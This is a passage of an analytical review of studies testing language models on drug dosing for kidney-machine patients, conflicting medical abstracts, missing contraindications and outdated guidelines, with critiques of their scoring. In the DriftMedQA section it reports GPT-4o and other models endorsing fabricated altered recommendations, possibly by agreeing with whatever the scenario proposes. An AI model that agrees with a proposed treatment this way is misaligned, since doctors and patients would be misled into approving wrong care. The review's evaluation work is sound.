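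For each patient, the prompt specified the bacterium *Pseudomonas* and its minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest drug level that stops it from growing. The dose had to keep the level of unbound drug in the blood above the MIC at all times. The researchers also asked about a stricter target of four times the MIC.

The woman's case shows why looking up a dose by kidney function may not be enough. The Cockcroft–Gault equation gives her a creatinine clearance of 115 × 60 ÷ (72 × 3.0) × 0.85, or about 27 mL/min. But the equation assumes a steady creatinine level, and hers is still rising. Since she makes no urine, her true clearance is close to zero. A tool that retrieved the correct dose for 27 mL/min could therefore recommend too much for her.

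Six researchers entered every prompt into every tool between 22 July and 30 September 2025, which produced 18 answers per tool. They used the free versions, except that two had institutional subscriptions to Microsoft Copilot. Each researcher also ran every prompt three times in one tool, opening a new browser session each time.

The researchers, who included kidney specialists, pharmacologists and pharmacists, had agreed on the correct doses beforehand, after reading the literature separately and discussing each case. Lexicomp provided the second standard. An answer was fully concordant if its dose, interval and infusion time matched the standard, and partly concordant if only the total daily dose did. Answers that gave a different daily dose or no dose were discordant. The researchers marked only the maintenance dose in the first reply.

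| Tool | Concordance with experts | Concordance with Lexicomp | Average variation in daily dose | Answers that cited sources | Answers that acknowledged uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% | 14 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% | 15 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% | 6 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
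| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% | 14 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

Variation here is the gap between the highest and lowest daily dose in the repeated runs, as a percentage of the lowest. If the lowest dose is 200 mg and the highest is 2,000 mg, the variation is 900%. Claude's figure excludes the runs in which Claude declined to give a dose.

### One set of answers, two scores

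OpenEvidence scores 22 points lower when its answers are measured against Lexicomp instead of the experts. Claude scores almost 42 points lower and falls from joint second place to fifth, below ChatGPT. Copilot's score stays the same. The same answers from the six tools average 63% against the experts and 47% against Lexicomp.

Each patient accounts for six of a tool's 18 answers, so if the experts and Lexicomp disagreed about only one patient, a tool's scores against the two standards could differ by at most a third. Claude's scores differed by more than that, so the experts and Lexicomp must have disagreed about at least two of the three patients, assuming all 18 answers counted equally against both standards.

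Neither standard is clearly right. The experts could consider details such as the machine's flow rate, and they settled their answers before seeing the tools' answers. But they acknowledge that their reading of the literature reflects an ongoing debate, and that specialists often recommend a range of doses. Their standard may also favour OpenEvidence, which searches the same kind of journals they read, so the two could agree by relying on the same few papers even if those papers were wrong. For a hospital that takes its doses from Lexicomp, 72.3% is the more relevant score.

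The two scores also limit how much of the error this disagreement can explain. If each answer were marked against whichever standard suited it better, Gemini could score no more than 33.6%, the sum of its two scores. It would still lose about two-thirds of the marks, so the conflict between the experts and Lexicomp can't account for most of its errors. Its answers could have matched some other published source, which the study did not check. OpenEvidence would score at least 94.3% under the same marking, so at least 22 of the 27.7 points it lost against Lexicomp come from the choice of standard.

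The marking rules also count giving no dose as a wrong answer. This affected Claude, which acknowledged uncertainty in every answer and sometimes gave no dose. The rule is reasonable for testing whether a tool can produce a correct dose, but when the right dose for a patient is in dispute, the safest answer may be to decline and refer the doctor to a specialist.

### Real sources and unstable doses

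All the sources that Perplexity cited were real and suited the patient's age and condition. Yet when a researcher repeated the same prompts, the highest daily dose was on average 263% above the lowest, or more than three and a half times as large. ChatGPT's sources were also real, and 15 of its 18 answers used pharmacokinetic equations, which describe how a drug moves through the body. The researchers judged all of these equations appropriate, but ChatGPT's doses varied the most, by 469% on average. OpenEvidence used no such equations and its doses varied the least, but its average variation of 50% is still large for a drug dose. A doctor who asks only once can't tell that the dose would change if the prompt were run again.

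These figures are rough because, for each tool, one person ran each prompt only three times. The cause of the variation is also uncertain. Hambrick and colleagues attribute it to language models choosing each word partly at random. That is probably a large part of it, but their explanation describes a model working from its training text, and some of these tools also search for documents. If repeated searches return papers that recommend different doses, the answer will change because the sources conflict. In both cases, the doctor would see a new dose with real citations.

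A test could separate the two causes by saving the retrieved passages and having the model answer repeatedly from the same ones. Any remaining variation would come from the model. Hambrick and colleagues used the tools as ordinary users do and saw only the finished answers, so they could measure the variation but not how much came from the search and how much from the writing.

### A dose too low and a dose too high

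One of Claude's answers about the two-year-old girl recommends between a quarter and a half of the meropenem she needs. It starts well, adjusting the machine's flow to her body surface area (8,000 × 0.3 ÷ 1.73, or about 1,390 mL an hour) and using a published model of meropenem to work out how quickly the drug should leave her body. But it then recommends a continuous infusion of 320 to 400 mg a day without showing how it derived that dose. The consensus in the literature is 80 to 120 mg per kg a day, or 800 to 1,200 mg for a 10 kg child.

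The calculation may have allowed only for the drug that the machine removes. During a continuous infusion, the level in the blood settles at the infusion rate divided by the clearance. A dose of 320 to 400 mg a day is about 13 to 17 mg an hour, and dividing that by a clearance of 1.39 litres an hour gives roughly 10 to 12 mg per litre. The MIC was 2 mg per litre, so the dose seems to meet even the stricter target of 8 mg per litre. But the girl still makes urine, so her own kidneys would also remove some of the drug and lower the level.

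The answer also gives the infusion rate in the wrong units, as 13 to 17 mg per kg per hour. Those numbers are the hourly rate in mg for the whole child, and the rate per kg is 1.3 to 1.7 mg an hour. A nurse who set the pump to the rate as written would give the girl between 3,120 and 4,080 mg a day, at least two and a half times the top of the consensus range. She would get far too little or far too much, depending on which line of the answer the staff followed.

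Too little meropenem may leave the infection alive, which could be fatal in a child with two failing organs. Antibiotics in this family can also poison the nervous system if the dose is too high. The researchers warn that an answer with convincing equations may be more dangerous than no answer, because a hurried reader is more likely to trust it.

Copilot made the opposite mistake with cefepime, twice recommending 4,000 to 6,000 mg a day for a patient who was making no urine. The upper figure is a full dose for a serious infection in an adult with healthy kidneys. The kidneys clear most of the drug, so when they fail it can build up from one dose to the next and cause confusion or seizures. In a critically ill patient, doctors could mistake those symptoms for effects of the illness.

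Copilot still scored 69.3% on both standards. Every wrong daily dose counts the same, whether it is slightly low or toxic, so concordance is a poor measure of how much harm a tool might do.

Nearly all the answers (98%) recommended measuring the drug level in the patient's blood, which could catch either mistake if the hospital can get the result in time. But Hambrick and colleagues point out that these tools are most attractive where doctors have little access to kidney specialists or clinical pharmacists, and people there may be least able to recognise a bad answer.

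### Which errors come from conflicting sources

Models also get doses wrong when the rules are clear. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, tested eight models on 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, using the dosing limits on the product labels as the answer key. The models, several of them small or old, answered between 44.8% and 62.2% of the questions correctly. Always answering "no" would have scored 49.6%. Each model approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses the rules prohibited. GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the daily total stayed within 4,000 mg, even though the limit for a single dose is 1,000 mg.

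The same test shows that consistent answers can be wrong. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer in 93.6% of repeated runs but was right on only 54.8% of the questions. Giving the models a sheet of drug facts improved their accuracy, but it could also make them fail to notice that information was missing, such as the time of the person's last dose. A system that retrieves the right drug label may also miss such gaps.

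Even here, published limits appear to conflict slightly. The general daily maximum for paracetamol is 4,000 mg, but the label for Tylenol Extra Strength sets it at 3,000 mg. Kousar and colleagues used the product's limit, so a model that applied the general one would be wrong by their standard, even though that figure is also published.

In the kidney study, the meropenem unit error is clearly an arithmetic mistake, because the working is visible. The clearest sign of source conflict is an answer that matches the experts but not Lexicomp. Most of the other errors have no identifiable cause. Copilot's cefepime dose, for example, could come from a passage about patients with healthy kidneys, from a source that favours high early doses in case the kidneys recover, or from the model's memory. To distinguish between these causes, the researchers would have needed to see what each tool retrieved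 and compare every discordant dose with the wider literature.

Readers can't tell the cause from an answer's tone either. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* advises doctors that a confident answer on a contested topic means the search missed the debate, but the model may also have had both sides in its prompt and written up only one. In the kidney study, which used questions that specialists dispute, the tools acknowledged uncertainty in 37% of answers on average, and OpenEvidence did so in half of its answers.

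In July 2026, after those tests, OpenEvidence introduced a feature that grades the quality of medical literature using GRADE, a standard framework for rating how certain medical evidence is (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). This could warn a doctor that a dose rests on weak studies. It would be less useful for choosing between two doses that both rest on weak studies, as many doses for patients on kidney machines probably do. A paper's grade also doesn't show whether the tool has summarised the paper correctly.

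## Medicine leaflets against PubMed abstracts: the Australian benchmark

To measure the harm that conflicting documents do, researchers have to control which documents the model receives, and outsiders can't do that with a commercial tool such as OpenEvidence. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment with that control. The researchers gave five language models research abstracts about medicines, varied how much the abstracts seemed to contradict one another, and compared the models' answers with Australia's official patient leaflets.

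### Leaflets as the answer key

Australian pharmacies hand out a Consumer Medicine Information leaflet with prescription medicines. The manufacturer writes it, as the Pharmacy Guild of Australia's *Consumer Medicines Information* explains, but the layout comes from the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the national medicines regulator. The first six headings in the TGA's *improved consumer medicine information template* are questions that a patient might ask. For abacavir, an HIV drug, the benchmark words them roughly like this:

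- Why am I using abacavir?
- What should I know before I use abacavir?
- What if I am taking other medicines with abacavir?
- How do I use abacavir?
- What should I know while using abacavir?
- Are there any side effects of abacavir?

Javadi and colleagues asked six questions about each of 1,476 medicines, 8,856 questions in total. They treated the text under the corresponding heading in each medicine's leaflet as the correct answer. The fourth question covers dosage.

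The evidence came from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. A program took the nouns and verbs from each question, searched for them together with the drug's name, and found nearly 400,000 results published between 1975 and 2025. For each question, it kept at most 20 abstracts spread over the available years, choosing the most cited from each year. This left 28,873 different abstracts. The search found no abstracts for 402 of the medicines.

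This search is poorly suited to finding doses. The program strips "How do I use abacavir?" down to its nouns and verbs, which leaves little except "use" and the drug's name. Those words could match almost any abstract about abacavir, whether or not it gives a dose. When an abstract does give one, that dose may differ from the leaflet's because the trial took place in another country or tested a use that Australia has not approved.

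### How the contradiction score works

Nobody could read 28,873 abstracts to find the conflicts, so Javadi and colleagues automated the job. The method compares every two abstracts retrieved for the same question:

1. It splits both abstracts into sentences and turns each sentence into a vector.
2. It keeps the pairs of sentences, one from each abstract, whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.
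3. A classifier trained on medical text gives each pair three probabilities: that one sentence supports the other, that they contradict each other, and that neither is true.
4. The highest contradiction probability among all the pairs becomes the score for the two abstracts.

An abstract's own score is the average of its scores against all the others:

C(a) = [c(a, b₁) + c(a, b₂) + … ] ÷ (n − 1)

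where c is the score from step 4 and n is the number of abstracts retrieved for the question. If an abstract scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 against three others, its average is 0.6.

Step 4 makes false alarms likely. Two abstracts of ten sentences each can form 100 sentence pairs. Suppose 50 of them pass the similarity test and the classifier wrongly gives 2% of harmless pairs a high contradiction probability. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, and one is enough to mark the two abstracts as contradictory. The published counts suggest that something like this happened. Of the 28,389 documents that Javadi and colleagues sorted by score, 56% had an average score of at least 0.6 and 29% had one of at least 0.8. Medical studies often disagree, but it is unlikely that more than a quarter of abstracts contradict nearly everything else on the same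 question.

Scores were also higher for newer abstracts. From 2010 onwards, about half or more of the documents in each five-year period scored at least 0.6. Javadi and colleagues attribute this to the growth of research and the overturning of older consensus. But abstracts have also become longer, which gives the method more chances to find a pair that looks contradictory.

The classifier can also misjudge doses because it compares two sentences without the rest of their abstracts. Apixaban's doses for stroke prevention and for lung clots, for example, would seem to contradict each other if the conditions appeared only in neighbouring sentences. The classifier gives a single contradiction probability, which doesn't distinguish direct contradictions from those that context explains, or show the reason for a difference. *BioDivergence* (2026), a benchmark of conflicting biomedical abstracts,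 has separate categories for the two and records the reason for a difference along 13 dimensions.

### Three ways to choose the abstracts

Each model answered from three selections of abstracts: the "most similar", the "most contradictory" and the "least contradictory". All three came from the same pool of up to 20, so for questions with few abstracts the selections must have overlapped heavily. The models were prompted to use only the abstracts and to reply "Insufficient evidence" if those were not enough.

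The contradictory selection took the abstracts with the highest average scores, but those scores measure disagreement with the whole pool, so the selected abstracts may agree with one another. Suppose seven of ten abstracts recommend a high dose and three a low one, and a perfect classifier scores each conflict 1 and each agreement 0. Each low-dose abstract conflicts with seven of the other nine and averages 0.78, while each high-dose abstract conflicts with three and averages 0.33. The top three would be the low-dose abstracts, which agree completely, and the "least contradictory" selection would contain only high-dose abstracts. Neither selection would include a conflict. Experiments that pair a correct document with an incorrect one, such as *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), avoid this problem.

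The "most similar" selection is also less simple than its name suggests. Its ranking formula combines two parts:

score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × date

Here α sets the balance between the relevance part and the date part. The relevance part rewards similarity to the question and subtracts points for similarity to another abstract in the pool. The date part is the abstract's year minus the earliest year in the pool, divided by the number of years the pool spans. In a pool that runs from 1980 to 2020, an abstract from 1980 gets 0, one from 2000 gets 0.5 and one from 2020 gets 1. The date part therefore favours newer papers, although Javadi and colleagues call it a "temporal diversity score" and describe it as favouring documents from different periods. The spread over time comes only from the earlier step that built the pool.

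The "most similar" abstracts therefore differ from the other two selections in relevance, repetition and age, as well as in how much they contradict one another. Any of these differences could change the answers. Another aim of the study was to measure the effect of outdated abstracts, but none of the three selections separates old abstracts from new ones, so that effect remains unknown.

### The fall in word overlap

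The main measure was ROUGE-1, which counts the individual words that an answer shares with a reference text. A score of 1 means both contain the same words, and 0 means they share none.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Most similar | Least contradictory | Most contradictory | Fall from most similar to most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.27 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 9.1% |
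| Falcon3 | 7.5 | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 | 3.9% |
| Med-LLaMA3 | 8.0 | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 | 14.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 21 | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 14.0% |
| Mixtral | 46.7 | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 19.6% |

Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory documents reduced the score by 18.2% on average, but the falls in their table average about 12%, and only Mixtral's is larger than 18.2%. They also report an average fall of 8.3% in a second measure, the cosine similarity between the answer's vector and the leaflet's, but 8.3% is Mixtral's figure, and the average for all five models is about 5%.

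Even 12% overstates the effect of contradiction. Averaged over the five models, the score was 0.131 with the most similar abstracts, 0.118 with the least contradictory and 0.114 with the most contradictory. So about three quarters of the fall occurred even when the system picked the abstracts with the fewest apparent conflicts. A loss of relevance could explain that part, but contradiction can't. Comparing the least and most contradictory abstracts is fairer, because neither selection used the relevance ranking. The average fall between them is only about 4%, and some of that could still come from other differences, such as the age of the abstracts.

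Some of the conclusions about individual models don't match the table either. The article describes GPT-OSS as the most consistent of the five, although Falcon3's score fell by much less. It also suggests, based on Mixtral's result, that larger models may be more vulnerable to conflict. But Falcon3's score fell by 4% and Med-LLaMA3's by 14%, although the two models are almost the same size.

Very high contradiction scores were about as common at every level of relevance, occurring in 29% of the lowest-ranked documents, 30% of the middle ones and 26% of the highest. The article nevertheless reports that abstracts of middling relevance were the most likely to conflict with others, because the largest group in its counts, 5,492 documents, had middling ranking scores and very high contradiction scores. But most of the documents had middling ranking scores.

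All five models were small or old compared with those in current clinical tools, and the smallest had only 270 million parameters. A stronger model might detect and explain more of the conflicts, or it might write a smoother answer that hides them. The benchmark could not distinguish between these outcomes because it did not measure whether answers mentioned a disagreement.

### Why overlap says little about a dose

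A dangerous dose can score much higher than a safe one. In its usual form, ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose a leaflet's instruction is "Take 5 mg twice a day":

| Answer | Shared words | ROUGE-1 | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 50 mg twice a day | 5 | 0.83 | Ten times too high |
| The usual dose is one 5 mg tablet in the morning and one in the evening | 2 | 0.18 | Correct |

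The leaflets' standard wording adds to the problem. In the TGA's template, the full section on using the medicine has one slot for the dose, surrounded by stock sentences about missing a dose, taking too much and phoning the Poisons Information Centre. Research abstracts contain almost none of this advice, so if the reference answer includes it, a model that leaves it out loses marks even if its dose is right. This may be one reason the best model scored only 0.163.

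As in the kidney study, a model scores badly when it abstains, here because "Insufficient evidence" shares few words with any leaflet. Its score would therefore fall whether conflicting abstracts made it more cautious or led it into error.

Javadi and colleagues report only combined scores for all six headings, so it is unclear whether conflict affected answers about doses more or less than answers about side effects. A direct test would compare the amount, unit and interval in each answer with those in the leaflet. Hambrick and colleagues did something similar by hand for three patients. Doing it for 1,476 medicines would be harder, because many have different doses for different patients and uses, but it would measure errors that could harm patients.

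### Searching for the other side

The Australian benchmark covers only conflicts among abstracts that the system has already found. If the search returns only one side, the system has no conflict to detect. *Negation is Not Semantic*, by Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues at GE HealthCare (2026), describes how often this happened in a 2025 competition at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Each system received a sentence from a medical answer and had to find up to three PubMed abstracts that supported it and up to three that contradicted it.

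The systems were far better at finding supporting abstracts than contradicting ones. A language model graded them on F1, which combines the share of returned abstracts that were right with the share of all the right abstracts that a system found. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best score was 67.7 for supporting abstracts and 15.7 for contradicting ones. Contradicting abstracts are rarer, which accounts for some of the gap. Human assessors checked eight of the entries. Three of these found no valid contradictions according to the article's table, or four according to its text, and the best entry found only 10% of the valid contradictions.

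Contradicting abstracts are hard to find partly because "the drug reduces strokes" and "the drug does not reduce strokes" are about the same subject, so an embedding model gives them similar vectors. The team tried several remedies on 188 claims from an existing dataset, 64 of which had a contradicting abstract. They measured how near the top of the list the right abstract came, on a scale where 1 means always first. For contradictions, a plain keyword search scored 0.109, while rewriting each claim as 25 negative queries scored 0.023. The best results, 0.750 with a keyword search and 0.766 with embeddings, came from searching more deeply and then discarding every sentence without a negative phrase such as "no evidence of".

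This filter would miss most dose conflicts. "The recommended dose is 5 mg" and "the recommended dose is 2.5 mg" contradict each other without any negative phrase, so the filter would discard both. The method suits disputes over whether a treatment works. For doses, a system would need to compare the numbers, their units, and the patients and indications they apply to.

### Warnings that the search never returns

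In some conflicts, one side hardly appears in the documents. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied how fully ordinary medical text records a drug's benefits and dangers. They compared indications with contraindications, the conditions that make a drug unsafe for a patient.

The researchers took three indications and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to diseases, giving 1,722 of each kind. They then searched each drug's Wikipedia article and 40 PubMed abstracts for the disease's name or a recognised alternative name. Half of the abstracts came from a search for treatment and half from a search for harm, so that the search would not favour benefits. They also searched the FDA labels of the 472 drugs that had one.

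| Text searched | Indications named | Contraindications named | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Whole FDA label (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

The odds ratio compares each drug's benefits with its own contraindications, so well-known drugs with long articles don't distort it. A ratio of 1 means both appear equally often in the text. Benefits clearly outnumber contraindications in Wikipedia and PubMed, but not in the FDA label.

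When the researchers replaced a general PubMed search with the one split between treatment and harm, the share of contraindications named rose only from 10.2% to 11.4%. Papers about a drug's toxicity seldom list the existing illnesses that should rule out its use.

The low percentages should be interpreted cautiously because PrimeKG is often more specific than a doctor would be. For example, it lists "adult-onset myasthenia gravis" as a contraindication to the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. The FDA label has a prominent warning about myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, but the study counted this as a miss because the label doesn't specify adult onset. The comparison between benefits and dangers is more reliable than either figure alone, but PrimeKG lists about three times as many contraindications as indications per drug, and a short text can't mention them all. The gap between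 the two figures remained after the researchers adjusted for this, although it was too small to distinguish from zero among facts from the longest lists.

A missing warning can hide a conflict between sources. Desvenlafaxine is an antidepressant, and its FDA label lists angle-closure glaucoma, a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure, as a risk. In this study, neither the drug's Wikipedia article nor its 40 abstracts named that condition. Suppose a doctor asks a system built on such texts whether desvenlafaxine would suit a depressed patient who is prone to this kind of glaucoma. Every passage in the prompt could support the drug, and a contradiction score would not reveal the conflict because the system never searched the label. In *Position*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that an answer for patients can mislead even when each sentence is accurate, because it leaves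 out something important or takes a fact out of context.

The models that Rayeed and colleagues tested could use a warning when they had one. The three models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions first from memory and then with a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed. When the passage named the right disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points for contraindications and 11.1 for indications. When it named neither the disease nor its broader family, accuracy fell, mainly because the models more often chose "Not enough information to tell", which they did 76% of the time for contraindications. That is the right response, but the question had asked directly about a danger and offered abstention as an option, whereas a doctor asking which antidepressant to prescribe does neither.

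The test also made retrieval look easier than it is. When a document contained the known answer, the researchers extracted the passage around it, but a real system has to find that passage itself.

One remedy is to search drug labels for questions about safety, but this works only if the system indexes the whole label. Only 2.6% of the contraindications in the study appeared in the "Contraindications" section, which is short and formal. The whole label contained 22.9%, mostly in the boxed warning, the general warnings or the notes on particular groups of patients. Four people read a sample of the sentences that mentioned a contraindicated disease and judged more than 80% to be warnings and only about one in ten to be outright prohibitions. For some patients, then, the risk described on the label has to be weighed against a favourable abstract, so the answer should present both.

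Rayeed and colleagues tested the remedy by replacing the Wikipedia and PubMed passage with one from the FDA label. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8% on the 135 contraindication questions where the label named the disease. It fell by 4.9 points on the other 211, so the gain over all the contraindication questions was only 3.2 points. Using the label for just the safety questions, and Wikipedia and PubMed for the rest, raised accuracy over the whole set by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.2).

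None of the questions concerned doses. A maximum dose is also a safety limit, and abstracts may well mention it less often than the dose a trial used, but the study did not measure that. If the label doesn't contain the answer either, Rayeed and colleagues recommend that the system abstain and tell the user which source it checked.

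## Changed recommendations for HIV and diabetes: the DriftMedQA benchmark

The Australian benchmark left the effect of outdated documents unknown. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied outdated advice more directly in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025, wrote an altered version of each to represent older advice, and tested whether seven language models could tell the two apart. They called the benchmark DriftMedQA, then renamed it ConflictMedQA when they published the work in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. There they described the altered recommendations as "incorrect", which is more accurate because they had made them up.

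### From recommendations to patient stories

The researchers altered each recommendation by hand in one of five ways.

| What changes | Pairs | Example of two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the advice | 53 | "May consider" or "should recommend" |
| Treatment | 46 | Metformin or a GLP-1 receptor agonist (two kinds of diabetes drug) |
| Diagnostic threshold | 42 | HbA1c of at least 6.5% or at least 7.0% |
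| Delivery of care | 32 | Lifelong monitoring or short-term surveillance |
| Patients covered | 22 | Adults under 60 or adults under 70 |

Qwen2.5-72B, which was also one of the seven models tested, then wrote 11 patient stories around each version of each recommendation. One story was neutral, and the other ten each included something that can sway a decision, such as the patient's self-diagnosis or income. That made 195 × 2 × 11 = 4,290 scenarios. In each one, the model under test had to endorse or reject the recommendation.

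### Scoring one pair

Half of the scenarios (2,145) contain current advice and half contain altered advice. Wu and colleagues used four scores:

endorsement = current recommendations endorsed ÷ 2,145

rejection = altered recommendations rejected ÷ 2,145

overall score = (endorsement + rejection) ÷ 2

conflict ratio = pairs with both versions endorsed ÷ pairs with at least one version endorsed

The article calls the first three External Concept Drift Alignment and the fourth the Internal Knowledge Conflict Ratio.

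Take the pair about HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, and suppose that 6.5% is the current threshold. The model reads one story that applies 6.5% and a matching one that applies 7.0%. It can answer in four ways:

| Current version (6.5%) | Altered version (7.0%) | Endorsement | Rejection | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | Rejects | 1 | 1 | Counts as no conflict |
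| Endorses | Endorses | 1 | 0 | Counts as a conflict |
| Rejects | Endorses | 0 | 0 | Counts as no conflict |
| Rejects | Rejects | 0 | 1 | Leaves the pair out |

A model that endorsed everything would score 0.5 overall, with a conflict ratio of 1. A model that answered by coin toss would also score 0.5 overall, but with a conflict ratio of about 0.33. An overall score of 0.5 therefore means that the model can't distinguish current advice from altered advice.

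Endorsing both versions of a recommendation is more serious in some cases than in others. A patient with an HbA1c of 7.8% is above both thresholds, so the contradiction wouldn't change her diagnosis, but at 6.7% it would. The conflict ratio counts both cases equally. It also counts a change from "may consider" to "should recommend" the same as a change from one drug to another.

### Agreement with both versions

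GPT-4o endorsed 90% of current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of altered ones, so it accepted about 60% of the recommendations it should have rejected. Its overall score of 0.65 was still the highest of the seven models. Qwen2.5-72B had a wider gap, endorsing 92% of current recommendations and rejecting 27.8% of altered ones. GPT-4o's two rates also imply a conflict ratio of at least 0.5, because a model that accepts 90% of one set and 60% of the other must accept both versions in at least half of the pairs.

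Some smaller models seemed better at rejecting altered advice, but Ministral-8B, which had the highest rejection score (0.80), mostly rejected current advice too. Its overall score was no higher than about 0.60, so it can't have endorsed more than about 40% of the current advice. It also had the lowest conflict ratio, 0.34, but a coin toss would give almost the same ratio. Larger models did not reliably contradict themselves less. Qwen2.5-72B had a higher conflict ratio than the 7B version for most kinds of change.

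GPT-4o could have scored as it did by tending to agree with whatever the story proposes, even if it had never learned an outdated guideline. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model detects wrong advice, which matters when a doctor or patient suggests a treatment. It measures less directly how often a model would give outdated advice unprompted.

### What retrieval changed

The retrieval system was very simple. It searched only the 195 current recommendations, with no old versions or other guidelines. For each scenario, it found the two recommendations whose vectors were most similar to the scenario's and added them to the prompt. The right recommendation was among them 92% of the time.

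Wu and colleagues ran this system with every model except Qwen2.5-72B. It raised endorsement of current advice in all six, but its effect on rejection varied. Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B became worse at rejecting altered advice and contradicted themselves more often. The conflict ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.70 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.34 to 0.40 in Ministral-8B.

Overall scores improved with retrieval, even though contradictions increased in these two models. An illustration with made-up counts, chosen to fit Llama-3-8B's published conflict ratios, shows how both can happen:

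| Per 100 pairs | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Current versions endorsed | 56 | 90 |
| Altered versions endorsed | 37 | 65 |
| Both endorsed | 29 | 64 |
| At least one endorsed | 64 | 91 |
| Overall score | 0.595 | 0.625 |
| Conflict ratio | 0.45 | 0.70 |

In this example, the model gains 34 correct endorsements and 28 wrong ones. Its overall score rises slightly, but it becomes much more likely to approve a wrong treatment proposed by a doctor. Anyone who tested a retrieval system only on questions whose right answer is "yes" would miss the increase in wrong endorsements.

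### Preference fine-tuning

Retrieval leaves the model itself unchanged. Preference fine-tuning alters it, by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. Wu and colleagues used a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Each training example consisted of a piece of clinical advice, a preferred response (w) that endorsed the current version, and a worse response (l) that endorsed the altered one. Training reduces this quantity:

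loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w) ÷ p₀(w)) − log(p(l) ÷ p₀(l))])

Here p is the probability the model being trained gives a response, and p₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor the researchers choose. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the bracket becomes log 4 and, with β set to 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

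The researchers trained only Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B, because they had limited computing power and no access to the weights of proprietary models. They trained each model until it chose correctly for all 195 pairs, then tested it on the patient stories. Training alone lowered Llama-3-8B's conflict ratio only from 0.45 to 0.43, while training and retrieval together lowered it to 0.26. The combination lowered Ministral-8B's ratio to 0.10. All three models scored best overall with both methods.

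These results probably overstate the method's value for future guidelines, because the stories tested the same 195 recommendations that the models had just memorised. A model can apply a memorised answer in a new setting, at least when the text is in its prompt, but the results don't show how it would handle a recommendation that changed after training. Each revision of a guideline would also require another round of training.

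Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) offer a fairer test of fine-tuning in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, although they trained on correct answers rather than preferences. They trained Qwen3-4B on American cancer guidelines, concentrating on recommendations the model had rejected, then tested it on 1,992 separate cases that required working out a cancer's stage. The best format of training questions raised accuracy from 57.6% to 64.8%, compared with 59.6% for simple retrieval. On a broader test based on clinicians' chats, fine-tuning slightly raised the score, from 0.247 to 0.263, while retrieval lowered it to 0.177. So training can improve performance on new cases without harming other abilities. The gain was modest, though, and the much larger GPT-5.4 reached 65.1% on the staging cases without special training.

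### Why retrieval increased contradictions

Wu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved passages interacted with what the two small models had learned in training. They add that retrieval may make a model more likely to affirm bad advice if the passage doesn't emphasise the detail that rules it out.

The second suggestion is more convincing. A clash with remembered guidelines is unlikely to be the main cause, because the altered recommendations were made up. A few may happen to match real older advice, but the models can't have learned most of them as former standards.

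A simpler explanation is that the two versions of a recommendation resemble each other. When a scenario applies an HbA1c threshold of 7.0%, the search returns a recommendation with nearly the same wording but a threshold of 6.5%. A small model could overlook the different number and take the passage as support for the scenario. It would then endorse more of both versions, as Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B did. The 8% of scenarios in which the search missed the right recommendation probably contributed little.

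The fine-tuning results fit this explanation too. After training, Llama-3-8B could pick the current version of every pair, but it still endorsed both versions in the stories almost as often as before. Its conflict ratio fell substantially only when the prompt also included the correct text. Perhaps the training taught it to look for small differences between versions, which helps most when there is a correct version to compare with.

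Two further runs could test this. The first would add an unrelated passage of the same length. If the models still endorsed altered advice more often, the extra text itself, rather than resemblance, would be making them more likely to agree. The second would add the right recommendation with the decisive detail marked. If contradictions then fell, the models had probably been overlooking that detail.

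### Advice that guidelines really replaced

Studies of real guideline revisions show that superseded advice can enter an answer from the model's memory or from an old document.

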